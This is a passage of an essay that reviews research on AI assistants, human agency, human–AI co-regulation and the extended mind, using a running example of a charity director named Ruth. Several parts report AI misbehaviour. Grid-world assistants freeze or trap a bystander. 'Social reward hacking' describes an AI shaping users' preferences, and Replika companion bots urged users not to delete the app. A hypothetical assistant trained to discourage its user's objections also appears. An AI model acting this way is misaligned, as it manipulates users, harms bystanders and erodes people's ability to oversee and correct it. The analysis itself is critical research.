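Eighteen people then tried the trained assistant on programming problems and compared it with an untrained version of the same model that made short suggestions. Neither they nor the researchers knew which was which. Seventy-eight per cent of participants said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the untrained version, and its suggestions were about half as long. People accepted 8.1 per cent of the trained assistant's suggestions and 6.2 per cent of the untrained version's, and they later deleted less of what they had accepted from the trained assistant.

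In simulations where another language model played the programmer, the method raised the success rate by an average of 192 per cent compared with training on suggestions of fixed or random length. All the tasks came from programming competitions, and a language model had written the programs used for training.

These results suggest that people like an assistant that does less and leaves the choices to them. But the method measures predictability, which Ellis and colleagues treat as a rough upper limit on how much influence the next words could have. A predictable sentence can still be important. If Ruth always gives way to her overbearing chairman, the most predictable reply to him is another concession, and an assistant that finished her predictable sentences would write it for her when she most needed to stop and think.

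### Harm to other people

An assistant that gives one person more control may take control from someone else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms, so her colleagues can't arrange their own work. The assistant can do this without intending to, or even representing the colleagues as people with plans.

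Yang and colleagues studied the problem in a simulated five-by-five grid, where a user and a bystander each try to reach their own goals and boxes block the way. They trained some assistants to maximise the user's effective empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help her reach it. For each condition, they tested 100 layouts, and the table gives the share in which the bystander had less influence over the next three steps than he would have had with an assistant that acted at random.

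| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants harmed the bystander in different ways. One pushed boxes towards his goal and then sat on it. Another left him trapped in a corner because freeing him did not help the user. When the assistants could freeze the bystander for three steps, those that inferred goals froze him repeatedly whenever he moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants treated his movements as interference. The empowering assistants already expected him to move at random, which may have given them less reason to freeze him.

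The problem therefore isn't limited to empowerment. Assistants that inferred the user's goal, as the standard model of alignment recommends, did at least as much damage in this test, and far more when they had the most power over the bystander. It's unclear how often this would happen outside a tiny grid, especially since the simulated bystanders never adapted or objected.

Yang and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of counting the bystander's empowerment as well, adding the two people's scores with equal weight. Across 106 layouts where the empowering assistant had reduced the bystander's influence, the combined objective increased that influence in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer of her goals, and the mathematics doesn't determine how much weight each person should have.

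A further difficulty with asking everyone what they want is that people may have reason to mislead the AI. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, extend the assistance game to an AI that serves several people with different goals, and point out that this problem follows from impossibility results in voting theory. If the charity's assistant divided the meeting room between Ruth and her deputy according to need, each could gain by exaggerating. Fickinger and colleagues study how far people are deterred from misleading the AI when doing so requires them to act against their own preferences. The deputy, for example, may not overstate his need if he has to sit through meetings he doesn't need to do it.

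### When more options are worse

Having more options isn't always good for a person. Frankfurt's unwilling addict would be better off if he couldn't get the drug. Options also take time to consider. Empowerment gives all options the same weight, so if Ruth can order any of 16 kinds of envelope, that choice counts for up to 4 bits, while the choice of whether to take a degree counts for 1 bit. An assistant that maximised the total might preserve her choice of envelopes and let the enrolment deadline pass.

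Commitments raise a similar problem. If Ruth enrols, she gives up her Tuesday evenings for several years. Her empowerment over the next few weeks falls, although in ten years she may be able to do jobs that are closed to her now. If empowerment is measured only a few steps ahead, enrolling would count as a loss. A longer horizon could correct this, but the assistant would have to predict much more.

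One reply is to count only options worth having. Mitelut and colleagues do this by limiting their score to goals that promote well-being. This deals with the cases of the addict and the envelopes, but it gives up the main attraction of empowerment, that the AI didn't need to know what was good for the person. The assistant would again have to learn Ruth's goals or rely on someone else's list of what is good for her.

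A more modest reply keeps empowerment as a safeguard. The assistant would serve Ruth's goals as well as it could learn them, but would need her explicit agreement before closing off any option she could not easily recover. She could still lock away her phone or sign up for a degree, because she would be the one giving up the options. This use of the measure seems more defensible. It would not have protected her plan to study, though, because she decided to drop the plan herself and the course may still be open next year.

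Ruth's case shows why empowerment can't be used as a measure of autonomy. Empowerment measures how much a person's actions influence the world, but not what influenced those actions. If the assistant quietly changed what Ruth wanted and left all the lift buttons working, her maximum empowerment would still be 2 bits.

### HumanAgencyBench

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) test more directly how AI assistants treat their users. They define human agency as a person's capacity to wilfully shape her future by acting in her environment. They drew on theories of agency to identify six behaviours that should support it, and wrote tests for each. For each behaviour, GPT-4.1 generated 3,000 imaginary user messages and rated their quality, and the researchers kept a varied set of 500. OpenAI's o3 then graded the assistants' replies out of ten, deducting points for specified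 faults.

In one test, a student asked why a statistic fell as she added variables to her model, and wanted guidance without a direct explanation. Claude 3 Haiku explained it anyway and scored 0. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked her what the statistic measures, suggested a small experiment, and scored 10.

The table gives the average percentage scores for all 25 models, together with the scores of two of the newest.

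| Behaviour | What the test involves | All 25 models | Claude 4.1 Opus | GPT-5 (Thinking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | The request lacks crucial information | 24.2 | 62.2 | 81.4 |
| Avoid value manipulation | The user holds an odd value that conflicts with, say, earning more | 42.1 | 34.9 | 56.2 |
| Correct misinformation | The message contains one false claim | 39.6 | 79.2 | 85.3 |
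| Defer important decisions | The user asks the AI to make a major life decision | 39.2 | 57.8 | 44.0 |
| Encourage learning | The user wants guidance without the answer | 33.5 | 62.0 | 32.8 |
| Maintain social boundaries | The user proposes a close personal or professional relationship | 33.0 | 23.9 | 16.2 |

Newer models did better on some measures and worse on others. They asked far more clarifying questions, as one would expect in the assistance game from an AI that is unsure of a person's goals. But on social boundaries, the Claude 4 models scored between 13 and 24 per cent, whereas two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one of Claude 3.5 Haiku had scored between 89 and 94. Anthropic's models had the highest overall scores of any developer but the lowest on avoiding value manipulation. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that greater capability does not reliably bring more support for agency.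 The newest models they scored date from August 2025, so the figures describe systems more than a year old.

They also asked 468 people to assess 900 of the replies. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, scores from o3, the AI grader, had an agreement of 0.58 with the people's average score, while individuals' scores had an agreement of only 0.32 with the average of the others. The AI grader matches average opinion better than a typical participant does, but the participants disagreed so much that their average is a weak standard.

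Some of that disagreement may be about agency itself. When users asked for a decision, assistants typically expressed hesitation and then recommended something, for which the benchmark deducts points. Someone who has thought hard about a job offer and wants a second opinion might reasonably prefer the recommendation and find a refusal patronising. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that some users will prefer assistants with lower scores. They describe the benchmark as a diagnostic tool and ask developers not to treat it as a leaderboard or a target.

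In the test for value manipulation, the imaginary users care about things like palindromes or particular colours, and the grader checks whether the assistant respects these values or steers the users towards money and other conventional benefits. Sturgeon and colleagues chose such odd values to keep moral and political disputes out of the scores. As a result, the test can detect open disagreement with a value the user has stated, but not slow influence on a value she is still forming.

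Each test also covers a single reply to a new user. Ruth's assistant could do well on all six behaviours every evening, asking about her week, getting the facts right and leaving the decision about the degree to her. Over two years, its summaries could still gradually change what she thought she could fit into her life.

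## The pair as the thing to be aligned

Tests of an AI alone can miss slow changes in the person who uses it, so some researchers want developers to align the person and the AI as a pair. On this view, something can be wrong with how Ruth and her assistant affect each other even if neither looks faulty alone.

### When the AI has shaped its supervisor

*AI as Part of Self* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) gives the fullest statement of this view. They doubt that constraining an AI from outside is enough, because whoever constrains it must be able to notice when something is wrong. An AI in daily use can weaken that ability by influencing what people attend to and how they see their choices. If the assistant never mentions insurance when it compares builders, Ruth may stop thinking about insurance and then not notice the omission.

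The argument is partly a reply to Parasuraman and colleagues, who wanted to keep people in charge through suitable levels of automation and well-judged trust. Gutoreva and colleagues read that approach as assuming that a supervisor who has lost control can regain it. They think this assumption fails for agents that carry out long tasks, and for any tool that changes the strategies its user relies on to check it.

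This is a good reason not to rely on Ruth alone, but a weaker reason to give up on outside constraint, because other people can supply it. An auditor who has never used the assistant could read a thousand of its comparisons and notice that they all leave out insurance, because it has not shaped his attention as it may have shaped Ruth's.

### Co-regulation

Gutoreva and colleagues propose an alternative called cognitive co-regulation, in which the person and the AI do different parts of the thinking and each limits the other. The division of labour is much like Licklider's. The person sets the goals and makes the value judgements, while the AI finds patterns in data and estimates probabilities. The mutual limits are a newer idea, and so is the claim, which draws on extended-mind theory, that the AI becomes part of the person's self.

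Gutoreva and colleagues worry about "unstructured delegation", in which an AI takes over the weighing of evidence and nothing maintains the person's own ability to do it. They accept some loss of skill, since people have always handed some of their thinking to writing and machines. Their example is the move from search engines to chatbots. When Ruth looked up damp walls on a search engine, she got a page of links from surveyors, builders and chemical firms, and had to judge which to believe. A chatbot searches, selects and summarises in one step. She gets a clear explanation and feels that she understands the problem, but she may not know which parts of the explanation came from a firm that sells damp treatments.

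To prevent this, Gutoreva and colleagues want AI systems to justify their answers, show how uncertain they are, draw on varied sources and reveal where information came from. Systems should also prompt people to check information when the stakes are high, and let them see what the AI is focusing on so that both can attend to the same things. An assistant that met these demands while comparing builders for Ruth might link each figure to a line in a quote, mark the figures it had estimated, and advise her to ring a former client before signing.

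Someone who sees the assistant as a separate party could accept all of this. On the pair view, Ruth's role also has to adapt. If she no longer knows enough about building work to use the links and warnings, the arrangement is faulty, even if the assistant does its part well.

### Measuring the coupling

Gutoreva and colleagues suggest two ways to measure how closely a person and an AI are coupled. One is the mutual information between their decisions over repeated interactions. The other is how much the person's conclusions differ from the AI's suggestions under matched conditions.

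Suppose the assistant recommends approving half of the charity's repair requests, and Ruth approves half. If her decisions are unrelated to its recommendations, the mutual information between them is 0 bits. If she agrees with the assistant three times in four, on approvals and refusals alike, it is about 0.19 bits, and if she always agrees it is 1 bit. But it is also 1 bit if she always does the opposite, or if the assistant has merely learnt to predict what she would have decided anyway. Mutual information measures how closely her decisions and the recommendations are connected, but not which influences the other or whether the connection is good for Ruth. Comparing them would tell us more if she made some of her decisions before seeing the assistant's recommendations.

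They also cite work by Ziyang Guo and colleagues that distinguishes deferring too often or too rarely from deferring on the wrong occasions. Suppose the assistant is the better judge of six repair requests in ten, and Ruth of the other four. If Ruth defers on six, she defers at the right rate. But if the assistant is the better judge of only three of those six, then whoever is the better judge decides only four of the ten. Such scoring needs a standard of good judgement that doesn't depend on the pair. One may exist for repairs, but it is much harder to find for Ruth's decision about the degree.

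### Objections to co-regulation

One objection is that an AI can't regulate anything jointly with a person, because it produces its output by statistical processes and has no real goals or intentions. Gutoreva and colleagues answer that they are concerned with how the interaction affects people's thinking and behaviour, which researchers can study without settling what the AI is.

Another objection is that real coordination requires partners who share an intention and adapt to each other at similar speeds. A developer can replace Ruth's assistant overnight, while her habits may take months to change. Gutoreva and colleagues point out that people often coordinate well despite unequal contributions, as experts do with novices. That shows partners don't have to be equal, but Ruth still differs from a novice because a human expert can't be replaced overnight with a version that behaves differently.

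Gutoreva and colleagues admit that nobody has directly validated their framework. They say it remains descriptive rather than explanatory until experiments isolate the effects it proposes. The continuous two-way influence they assume may occur only with sustained use, or only for some tasks and people. Claims based on chatbots may not hold for agents. They also note that their idea of the self comes mostly from Western traditions.

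### System 0

Part of their case rests on an idea called System 0. Daniel Kahneman distinguished fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, analytical thinking (System 2). Chiriatti, Ganapini and colleagues (2024), in *The case for human–AI interaction as system 0 thinking*, propose that AI now forms a layer beneath both. It processes information before the person sees it, and so shapes what her intuition and analysis have to work with.

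Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Expand the Human Mind* traces the idea to a search for dinner in Los Angeles. Giuseppe Riva, one of the researchers behind the proposal, and a colleague both searched Google Maps for restaurants and got very different results. Each could choose on impulse or after careful thought, but only from the places on the map. Riva thinks a layer that narrows people's options this way could improve their decisions, because it can sift more information than they have time for and find options that suit them for reasons they hadn't noticed.

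A more familiar worry than System 0 is that people accept an AI's answers without thinking. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave call this "cognitive surrender" and describe AI as a "System 3" that can supplement or replace a person's own thinking. *Before You Think* (Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues, 2026) argues for System 0 over this account. Ruth would surrender if she hired the top-ranked builder without reading the quotes. If she read both quotes carefully, but the assistant had already filtered out a third builder, System 0 would still have influenced her choice.

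Asking people to slow down and reason should reduce mistakes that come from surrender much more than mistakes that come from filtering, because careful reasoners still work with the options they have. To test this, an experimenter could give one group a full list of builders, a second group a list shortened by a personalised AI, and a third a list shortened at random, then ask half of each group to justify their choices in writing. If System 0 matters, the AI's shortlist should change people's choices even when they have to justify them.

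Such a result would show that selecting what people see influences them, which is already known from newspapers and shops. The claim that AI and user form a new psychological system needs more evidence. It would gain support if people who had used the AI for months kept overlooking the same kinds of option when they searched without it.

There is good evidence for the first step, that AI changes what reaches people. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment on Twitter in which some users saw posts in reverse chronological order and others saw a personalised timeline. Personalisation substantially amplified political messages, and mainstream right-wing parties gained more than left-wing ones. The result doesn't show how the change in what people saw affected their thinking.

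Julian Jara-Ettinger, a Yale psychologist and computer scientist, told Communications of the ACM that he would test a supposed cognitive system by asking what happens when it is taken away. Without System 2, people would have a fundamentally different kind of mind. He thinks losing writing would also change us fundamentally, since nobody could have invented rockets without it. But he doubts that people who don't use ChatGPT are so different from those who do.

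The test also depends on what "System 0" covers. *Toward a New Science of AI as Cognitive Infrastructure* (2025) applies the term to all outside supports for thinking, including older media. Under that definition, it would be hard to find anyone without System 0 to serve as a comparison.

### People who adapt to AI

*Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) reviews 411 papers published between January 2019 and January 2024 and finds that the research largely overlooked how people and AI change through long use. It proposes that alignment should run in two directions: developers fit AI to human values, and people learn to understand, criticise, work with and adapt to AI.

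Shen and colleagues treat a person's ability to criticize AI as part of the second direction of alignment, which they call "aligning humans to AI". Someone who has adapted well can say what is wrong with the AI's output, which counts against reading the phrase as a call for people to conform to a machine. Their proposal also makes this skill something to test. In one study they cite, explanations that AI developers considered effective did not help users find an AI's errors in practice.

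They also compare possible targets for the AI, including people's instructions, preferences and interests. They choose values, meaning that an AI should do what people morally ought to do, as individuals or society define it. They choose values over preferences partly because people adapt their preferences to circumstances.

### Goals formed within a relationship

Alignment research often assumes that a person's goals are stable and predate her use of the AI. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) argues that a lasting relationship with an AI changes both her goals and her judgement of how well the AI serves them. Developers then have neither fixed goals to align the AI with nor feedback that is independent of the AI's influence. Socioaffective alignment means aligning an AI with a person's goals while accounting for how the two influence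 each other.

The relationship need not be romantic or involve any feeling on the AI's part. Kirk and colleagues expect people to perceive a relationship more often as AI systems remember them, adapt to them and take on more of their work. They warn of "social reward hacking", in which an AI uses social cues to shape a person's preferences and perceptions in ways that increase its short-term reward but harm the person's long-term well-being. The reward might be a longer conversation or a better rating. Replika's companion chatbots, for example, have urged users not to delete the app.

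This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose Ruth's assistant sounds pleased when she accepts a draft and apologetic when she sends one back. She may start accepting weaker drafts to avoid the slight discomfort of sending them back, and training on her acceptances would then reinforce the tone that led to them.

Kirk and colleagues judge relationships with AI by three psychological needs: competence, autonomy and relatedness (a sense of connection with others). An assistant can serve one of these needs while undermining another. If Ruth brought it all the worries she used to share with her sister, she might feel well supported while she and her sister drifted apart. Kirk and colleagues also say researchers still need to study real relationships with AI over time, since much of what they know comes from single sessions.

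### Feedback across a population

Pedreschi and colleagues study the same mutual influence among large numbers of people. They focus on recommender systems, which suggest products, posts or routes. People's choices become training data, and the trained system influences their next choices, which are then used to train it again.

This loop can have effects that don't show up in any one user's case. Suppose ten people each read two books a year, all different, for a total of twenty titles. A recommender then persuades each of them to read four books, but the same four. Each person now reads more widely, but the group reads only four titles instead of twenty. Pedreschi and colleagues report that systems which recommend what similar customers bought may have both effects in online shops.

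More accurate systems may do more to narrow users' interests. In a theoretical analysis that Pedreschi and colleagues describe, a recommender with perfect knowledge of its users quickly narrowed their interests. Some randomness in users' choices and a larger pool of items slowed the narrowing.

People outside the pair can also suffer. In 2017, navigation apps sent so many drivers off congested highways and through the small town of Leonia, New Jersey, that residents couldn't get out of their driveways.

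To observe the whole loop, researchers would need records of what the system recommended, how people responded, and how the company retrained it on those responses. Companies rarely share these records. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) concludes that researchers still do not fully understand how these loops work or what their long-term effects are.

### The silent partner

Suppose Ruth keeps working with her assistant for another year. She used to reject about one in five of its recommendations, and by the end of the year she rejects none. The charity's letters go out on time, its roofs are sound, and she and the assistant never disagree.

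She may be silent because the assistant has learnt what she wants, or because she has found that it judges builders better than she does. Deferring to a more accurate AI on a well-defined task can be entirely rational (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). Or she may have stopped forming views of her own because objecting was tiring and seldom changed anything. Her response to a recommendation containing a mistake she would once have caught could show whether she still checks, but not whether she had good reason to stop.

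Agreement is therefore poor evidence that nothing is wrong. *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction* (Noller, 2025) reports Aagaard's warning against a "dogma of harmony", the tendency to assume that people and the technologies they think with cooperate to everyone's benefit. Ruth's silence may also benefit the developer, for instance if the developer takes a commission from certain builders.

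Gutoreva and colleagues can call the pair misaligned if Ruth no longer limits what the assistant does. But they also describe alignment as maintaining stable coordination between person and AI, which the pair has achieved. To fault the pair, they need their other requirement, that a person remain able to evaluate claims and take responsibility for her beliefs. That requirement applies to Ruth rather than to the pair.

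For Shen and colleagues, much would depend on whether she could still criticise the assistant. If she could but saw no need to, she might simply have adapted well. If she couldn't, the second direction of alignment would have failed, even if the assistant's choices still served good values.

Kirk and colleagues are more helpful on why Ruth fell silent. If she stopped objecting because the assistant always sounded hurt, this would look like social reward hacking. They want designers to help people recognise patterns in the relationship that they "would not reflectively endorse if made aware of them". By this standard, Ruth and the assistant are misaligned as a pair if she would reject the way she fell silent once she understood it.

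Pedreschi and colleagues are concerned with collective outcomes, so they have little basis for judging one pair. The loss of variety would concern them if hundreds of housing charities fell silent in the same way and all hired the same few builders. They could object even if every director was well informed and content.

### When dissent counts as an error

A thermostat compares a room's temperature with a target and works to remove any difference. Someone who sets a target for a person and an AI as a pair could similarly come to treat the person's objections as errors to remove.

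Suppose the developer scores Ruth and her assistant by the hours they save. Ruth objects to twenty of the assistant's hundred recommendations. Each objection takes half an hour to settle, and eight of them each prevent a mistake that would have wasted an hour. Her objections take ten hours and save eight, so the pair would score two hours better if she never objected. Training the assistant on this score would reward it for discouraging her objections. Yet one of them may have been a refusal to evict a tenant, which she made for reasons other than saving time.

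Treating the pair as the thing to be aligned makes this easier, because it allows adjustments to both the person and the assistant. If alignment means fitting the assistant to Ruth, a disagreement between them is a reason to examine the assistant. But if the disagreement itself is the fault, changing Ruth fixes it as well as changing the assistant does. Gutoreva and colleagues give health programs as an existing example of co-regulation. These programs keep estimating a person's state and offer support when she is most receptive. An assistant could use the same technique to help Ruth when she is overloaded, or to give her a doubtful recommendation when she is too tired to argue.

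Supporters of the pair view can reply that the person has more standing than the AI to set the target. Gutoreva and colleagues leave goals and judgements of value to the person, and Kirk and colleagues appeal to what the person would endorse on reflection. If Ruth's endorsement is the standard, her objections are evidence of what the target should be, and a score that penalises them measures the wrong thing.

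This reply seems right, but accepting it means dropping the part of the original claim that made the pair the source of the standard. The pair is still a useful place to look for faults and remedies, because the best remedy may be a change in how Ruth works, such as writing down her own view of the builders before she reads the ranking.

Asking the silent partner whether she is content would not be enough, since she would probably say yes. Someone would have to show her which objections she used to make, what became of them, and how the assistant's advice changed after they stopped. Even then, she would judge the arrangement by values it may have helped to form, a problem that formal work on changing preferences tries to address. Her endorsement also cannot settle what the pair owes to other people. If all the drivers who cut through Leonia had endorsed their route on reflection, residents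 would still have been unable to leave their driveways.

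## Whether it matters where the person ends

Whether the assistant is literally part of Ruth would matter in practice if it changed what she is responsible for, what counts as an attack on her, or what the developer may do to the assistant without asking her. It might also affect her autonomy, since a decision from part of herself seems more her own than one from a company's product.

### Devices that supply or remove moral agency

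Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, ask how an AI extender can change whether its user is a moral agent, someone whom others can fairly hold responsible. On their account, a moral agent can make free choices, can deliberate about what she ought to do in light of moral reasons, and is motivated and able to act on that deliberation. A person can meet these three conditions in some areas of life but not in others. They then imagine six people whose devices either supply or remove one of the conditions. The devices are hypothetical, but much of the technology for them exists.

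Mari and Reko differ in their capacity for free choice. Mari has borderline personality disorder, severe enough that she can't choose freely when her emotions are intense. A shirt with built-in sensors helps her control her impulses, so she can choose freely even then. Reko is a busy father who installs an assistant to plan his days. It schedules his tasks, drafts messages to his friends and sometimes advises him to drop a task. After a while his choices come from the assistant, and he feels that he is no longer in charge.

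Riku's device improves his moral deliberation, while Jari's corrupts it. Riku can't read other people's emotions, so he often fails to notice that he has upset someone, though he would like to know. A helmet that detects emotion in faces, movements and voices gives him the information he needs to work out how to respond. Jari buys a device to improve his memory. It sometimes misfires and shows him vivid scenes that never happened, and he begins to rely on false beliefs about his past with other people when he reasons about what he owes them.

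Lisa, who is depressed, knows what she ought to do but can't get started. Her "motivation pump" tracks her moods, recommends when to act, and injects chemicals that raise her endorphins and dopamine. Sari is tired of the effort of being good and hands her hard moral decisions to a "moral enhancer". She keeps doing the right thing, but the enhancer's prompts don't feel like hers, and she gradually stops caring about acting on them.

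Telakivi and colleagues admit that motivation is harder to supply than self-control or emotional recognition. Lisa's case is also difficult because Hernández-Orallo and Vold don't count drugs as extenders. The part of the pump that injects chemicals therefore would not qualify, though the part that tracks her moods and times her actions might.

### Helpful parts and harmful intruders

Telakivi and colleagues notice that we describe the good and bad cases differently. We readily say that Riku and his helmet together make up a moral agent, but we would rather describe Jari as a moral agent obstructed by a faulty device. Yet each man has coupled a device to one of his mental capacities, so it isn't obvious why one device should count as part of the agent and the other should not.

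They defend the difference by separating the question of which parts make up a system that thinks from the question of which parts make up an agent. A moral agent is whatever has the three capacities, so its parts are the things that provide those capacities. Riku's helmet helps provide one of them, while Jari's memory device damages one. The two devices could therefore have the same place in a description of how each man thinks but different places in a description of who is acting.

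The cases suggest that the rule depends on what a device does to someone's capacities, not on whether we approve of the result. Sari's enhancer produces good conduct but still counts as an intruder because it weakens her motivation. If Riku used his new skill to find out which remarks hurt people most, we would disapprove, but the helmet would still provide a capacity he needs as a moral agent. We would also blame him more than before, because he would now understand what he was doing.

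Part of the difference also has a simpler explanation. Reko lets his assistant make his plans, and Sari buys her enhancer to outsource decisions. By Hernández-Orallo and Vold's definitions, both may have stopped using an extender and started handing over the task. If so, we regard their devices as separate from them for the same reason we regard a translation agency as separate from its client.

That explanation doesn't cover Jari, who still deliberates for himself, using memories his device supplies. If his brain had produced the false scenes, we would say his memory was failing him, not call it an intruder. To be consistent, the rule must treat a faulty device and a faulty part of the brain alike. It could exclude the faulty part of the brain from the agent too, much as Frankfurt's unwilling addict disowns his craving. But then the rule would separate whatever supports a person's capacities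 from whatever undermines them, rather than people from their tools, and we would have to know which of these a device does before we could say whether it is part of the agent.

The asymmetry is therefore principled, but we can't use it to determine whether Ruth's assistant threatens her autonomy. Before calling the assistant part of her as an agent, we would have to find out whether it has left her able to choose, deliberate and act on her conclusions, and by then we would already know whether it threatens her autonomy.

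### Responsibility for what the two produce

Clowes, Smart and Heersmink (2024), in *The Ethics of the Extended Mind*, give an example in which blame seems to depend on where the person ends. Janet, a recruitment consultant, relies on an AI system to assess candidates, and it turns out to discriminate against some of them. If the system is only a tool, attention falls on the developer, whose opaque software influenced her. If it is part of her mind, the biased decisions came from her own thinking, and we usually hold people responsible for such decisions. Credit seems to work the same way. Anna is an architect who designs with software she has mastered, and few people would credit her designs to its programmers.

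But the boundary alone doesn't settle either case. A driver who knew her brakes were failing is responsible for the crash, although the brakes aren't part of her. A surgeon who knowingly fits a faulty implant is responsible for the harm it does, even if the implant has become part of the patient. To judge Janet, we would need to know whether she had reason to suspect the system, whether she could have checked its decisions, and what the developer had told her about it. Anna deserves credit because she controls the design, whether or not the software is part of her mind.

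Telakivi and colleagues also consider whether users knew the risks when they took up a device. They add that opting out gets harder as more of ordinary life depends on such technology. Both points would apply to Ruth if she hired a builder based on a comparison that left out the scaffolding. If we instead held her responsible simply because the assistant was part of her, we would help firms shift the blame for their systems onto people, as Hernández-Orallo and Vold fear.

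A device can also affect how much praise someone deserves. Telakivi and colleagues describe Ilari, a young athlete with ADHD who sometimes bullies his teammates when he is anxious. His coach praises him for staying calm and tends not to blame him when he fails. Then Ilari gets a smartwatch that warns him when an attack is coming and suggests ways to calm down. Staying calm now takes less effort, so he may deserve less praise for it, and blaming him is fairer if he ignores the warning. Both judgments change because self-control has become easier for him, so we can make them without deciding whether the watch is part of him.

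### Damage to a device as an assault

If a phone is part of its owner's mind, breaking it looks like an attack on the owner. In *The Ethics of Extended Cognition*, Carter and Palermos (2016) argue that intentionally damaging a device can be a personal assault if the device is properly integrated into its owner's thinking. They reason that intentionally harming a part of a person responsible for her mental or other faculties is a personal assault, and that a properly integrated device can be such a part.

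Carter and Palermos support the first premise with a British legal precedent on bodily injury. It holds that the victim's body includes his organs, nervous system and brain, and that bodily injury can include injury to any part of the body "responsible for his mental and other faculties". They think this phrase identifies parts by their function, which leaves room for non-biological parts. But the phrase still refers to parts of the body, and they acknowledge the objection that the court meant nothing else.

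As the test of integration for their second premise, Carter and Palermos require that the person and the device continuously affect each other. A list of phone numbers fails because its owner only looks things up in it. They compare two people whose laptops a hacker has disabled with the same malicious program. One laptop is new, while the other's owner has spent two years arranging its folders, shortcuts and settings around the way he works. On their view, the hacker has damaged the first owner's property and assaulted the second owner.

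Carter and Palermos also discuss Neil Harbisson, a British artist who was born without colour vision and has a device fixed to his skull that turns colours into sounds. In 2012, police officers who thought he was filming them tried to pull it off. Carter and Palermos ask us to suppose the officers had left his body unharmed but scrambled the sounds, so that he heard the wrong colours. They think calling this property damage would be mere prejudice in favour of biology.

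One objection is that people can replace a device. Carter and Palermos reply that people may one day be able to replace bionic limbs just as easily, and destroying someone's arm would still be an assault. They concede that losing a laptop may not be so serious if a new one can run exactly as the old one did within a few hours, but then the concern becomes an attack on the owner's online accounts and stored copies. They claim only that the idea of extended assault deserves serious consideration.

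Ruiz Rivera (2026), in *Personal assault, property damage, and the hypothesis of extended cognition*, replies that their test of integration counts too much as part of the mind. He also argues that the moral conclusion is either a matter of terminology or a mistake. If "assault" just means intentional harm to a part of a person, then counting more things as parts of a person makes more harms count as assault, and nothing else has to follow. The conclusion is mistaken if it assumes that the right against assault always protects people more strongly than the right against property damage. A light shove can be an assault, but most novelists would choose it over the burning of their only manuscript, which is property damage.

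The label could still matter in court. Suppose someone deliberately wiped the two years of notes and settings in Ruth's assistant. A court that treated this as damage to property might award her the price of a subscription, whereas one that treated it as harm to her person would have to consider what she could no longer do. This is a good reason to compensate people for the loss of things they think with, but a law could do that without first establishing that the notes were part of her mind.

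### The patient who became one with her implant

Removing a device can do lasting harm. Rita Leggett, who had epilepsy, took part in the first human trial of an implanted device designed to predict seizures. She came to feel that she was a new person, with a self she could trust for the first time. "We became one," she says in *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*. The device was later taken out against her wishes.

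*How I became myself after merging with a computer* (Gilbert, Ienca and Cook, 2023) reports interviews with one participant over six years. She described a greater capacity to act and a stronger sense of continuity after receiving an implant, and lasting trauma after its removal. The researchers connect the trauma with the loss of that capacity to act. They knew of no earlier report of such a case.

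Interviews over six years are good evidence of what Leggett went through and how long it lasted. They can't show how common her experience is, and another patient with the same kind of device felt estranged from herself. They also can't show that the device was literally part of Leggett's mind, because people can feel at one with things that aren't part of them, such as a horse or a football team. Finally, they don't show how much of the harm came from losing a part of herself and how much came from living without warnings of seizures, which would be frightening whether or not the device was part of her mind.

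Cassinadri and Ienca (2024), in *Non-voluntary BCI explantation*, examine the same case under both theories. They conclude that it is legitimate to say either that her mind extended into the device or that the device supported her brain. They argue that on both views the sponsors and researchers had a duty to keep maintaining the implant, because it mattered so much to her agency and sense of self. They think the extended view better fits her conception of herself, identifies the mental harm more precisely, and implies stricter duties.

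Their case for a duty of maintenance is strong because it doesn't depend on where the person ends. The case for stricter duties is less clear. Someone who thinks the implant only supported her brain can still give full weight to her experience of it as part of herself and to how badly she suffered when she lost it. If those facts make the duty strict, the extended view helps people notice them but isn't needed to justify the duty.

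### When a company withdraws an assistant

Most people who rely on an AI have no implant, and a company can withdraw their assistant without surgery. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in 2026, which affected an estimated 800,000 users, many of whom protested. In *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, Bye and Kuhlmann (2026) object that commentators treated these protests as symptoms of unhealthy dependence, when the users were describing something they had lost. They point out that some people do some of their best thinking in long conversations with an AI, and mention autistic and other neurodivergent users, for whom talking to people can take a lot of effort.

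Bye and Kuhlmann draw on the extended mind, but their argument doesn't depend on it. Even if an AI is only scaffolding for a person's thinking and not part of it, they argue, anyone who systematically disrupts a working "reasoning environment" owes a justification in proportion to what the disruption destroys. Removing support that people rely on can harm them whether or not that support is part of their minds.

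On the extended view, a company would seem to need permission as well as a justification to alter an extender. Vold and Hernández-Orallo want informed consent even for an update because, on a strict reading, altering an extender is comparable to altering its user's brain. Clowes and colleagues show how hard this would be to apply. If a bug makes an app give a basketball fan wrong facts, fixing it changes her beliefs, on the extended view, yet she would expect the company to fix it. A security flaw may make an update urgent. And if the app depends on other online services that have changed, refusing the update may leave her with an app that doesn't work.

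They also imagine a company that tests a memory app on people with Alzheimer's disease, who come to depend on it. The company then wants to redesign the app for millions of others and can't afford to keep the early version running. Maximising benefits might mean sacrificing the first users, while an absolute ban on interfering with their minds might deprive everyone else of the redesigned app. Calling the app part of the first users' minds makes their loss vivid but doesn't determine how to weigh it against the benefit to the millions.

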